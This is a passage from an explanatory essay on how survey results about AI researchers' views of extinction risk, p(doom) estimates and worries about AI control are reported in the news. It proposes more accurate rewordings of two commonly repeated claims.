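The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. The team put 4.0% under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". Adding these to existential risk gives up to 8.4%, close to the 8.8% for misinformation, though the total is lower if some replies fell into more than one category. Some worries about alignment have nothing to do with catastrophe, so 8.4% is probably too high. But Karanam combined four categories to report that nearly 25% worried about how people use AI, and combining some categories but not others makes the contrast look sharper.

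Unlike its title, the article qualifies the 3% figure by noting that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI, so anyone who shares only the title leaves out that context.

### Extinction in the news

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) listed Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% alongside those of three better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure of 25%. Journalists quote these people partly because they have spoken about the danger, so the four are a convenience sample, however well they know the field, and their estimates do little to support the survey median of 10%.

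On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that people in the industry use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability of doom, but some mean extinction and others include lesser catastrophes. The article also warned that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the ESPAI results in a broadcast by TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington State. He put the median view at roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. Scher was more accurate than Harris because he said the figure was a median, and TVW attributed it to the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed.

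He still changed the question in two ways. "Kills us all" leaves out disempowerment, and the median for extinction alone would probably be lower than 10%. He also added a proviso about continued development that was not in the general question. Respondents who gave a lower answer because they thought humanity might stop in time could have given a higher one to Scher's version. The two changes would shift the median in opposite directions, and the data do not show which shift would be larger.

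### Two claims rewritten

The 2022 data support this version of the claim about half of AI researchers:

A 2022 survey asked machine-learning researchers to suppose that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of those who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

The 48% comes from the question with 559 answers, so it is more precise than a figure based on 162. "Who answered" limits the claim to people whose opinions the team has, and a writer with room should add that they were 13% of those contacted. "Machine-learning researchers" fits the two conferences better than "AI researchers" does. The "if" clause restores the assumption that respondents had to make, and "for example" shows that they could have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. A headline could keep the most important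 of these changes: "Nearly half of researchers in survey see at least a 10% risk of extreme harm from AI".

The claim that researchers are not concerned about existential risk could read:

When asked what worried them most about AI, about 3% of the researchers who replied mentioned existential risk, and up to another 5% mentioned control of AI or human disempowerment.

The first clause states the question, because a person's greatest worry is rarely their only one. The second adds the replies that the team counted separately, and "up to" allows for replies that fell into more than one category. "Not concerned" has to be removed, because the question was not whether existential risk concerned researchers.
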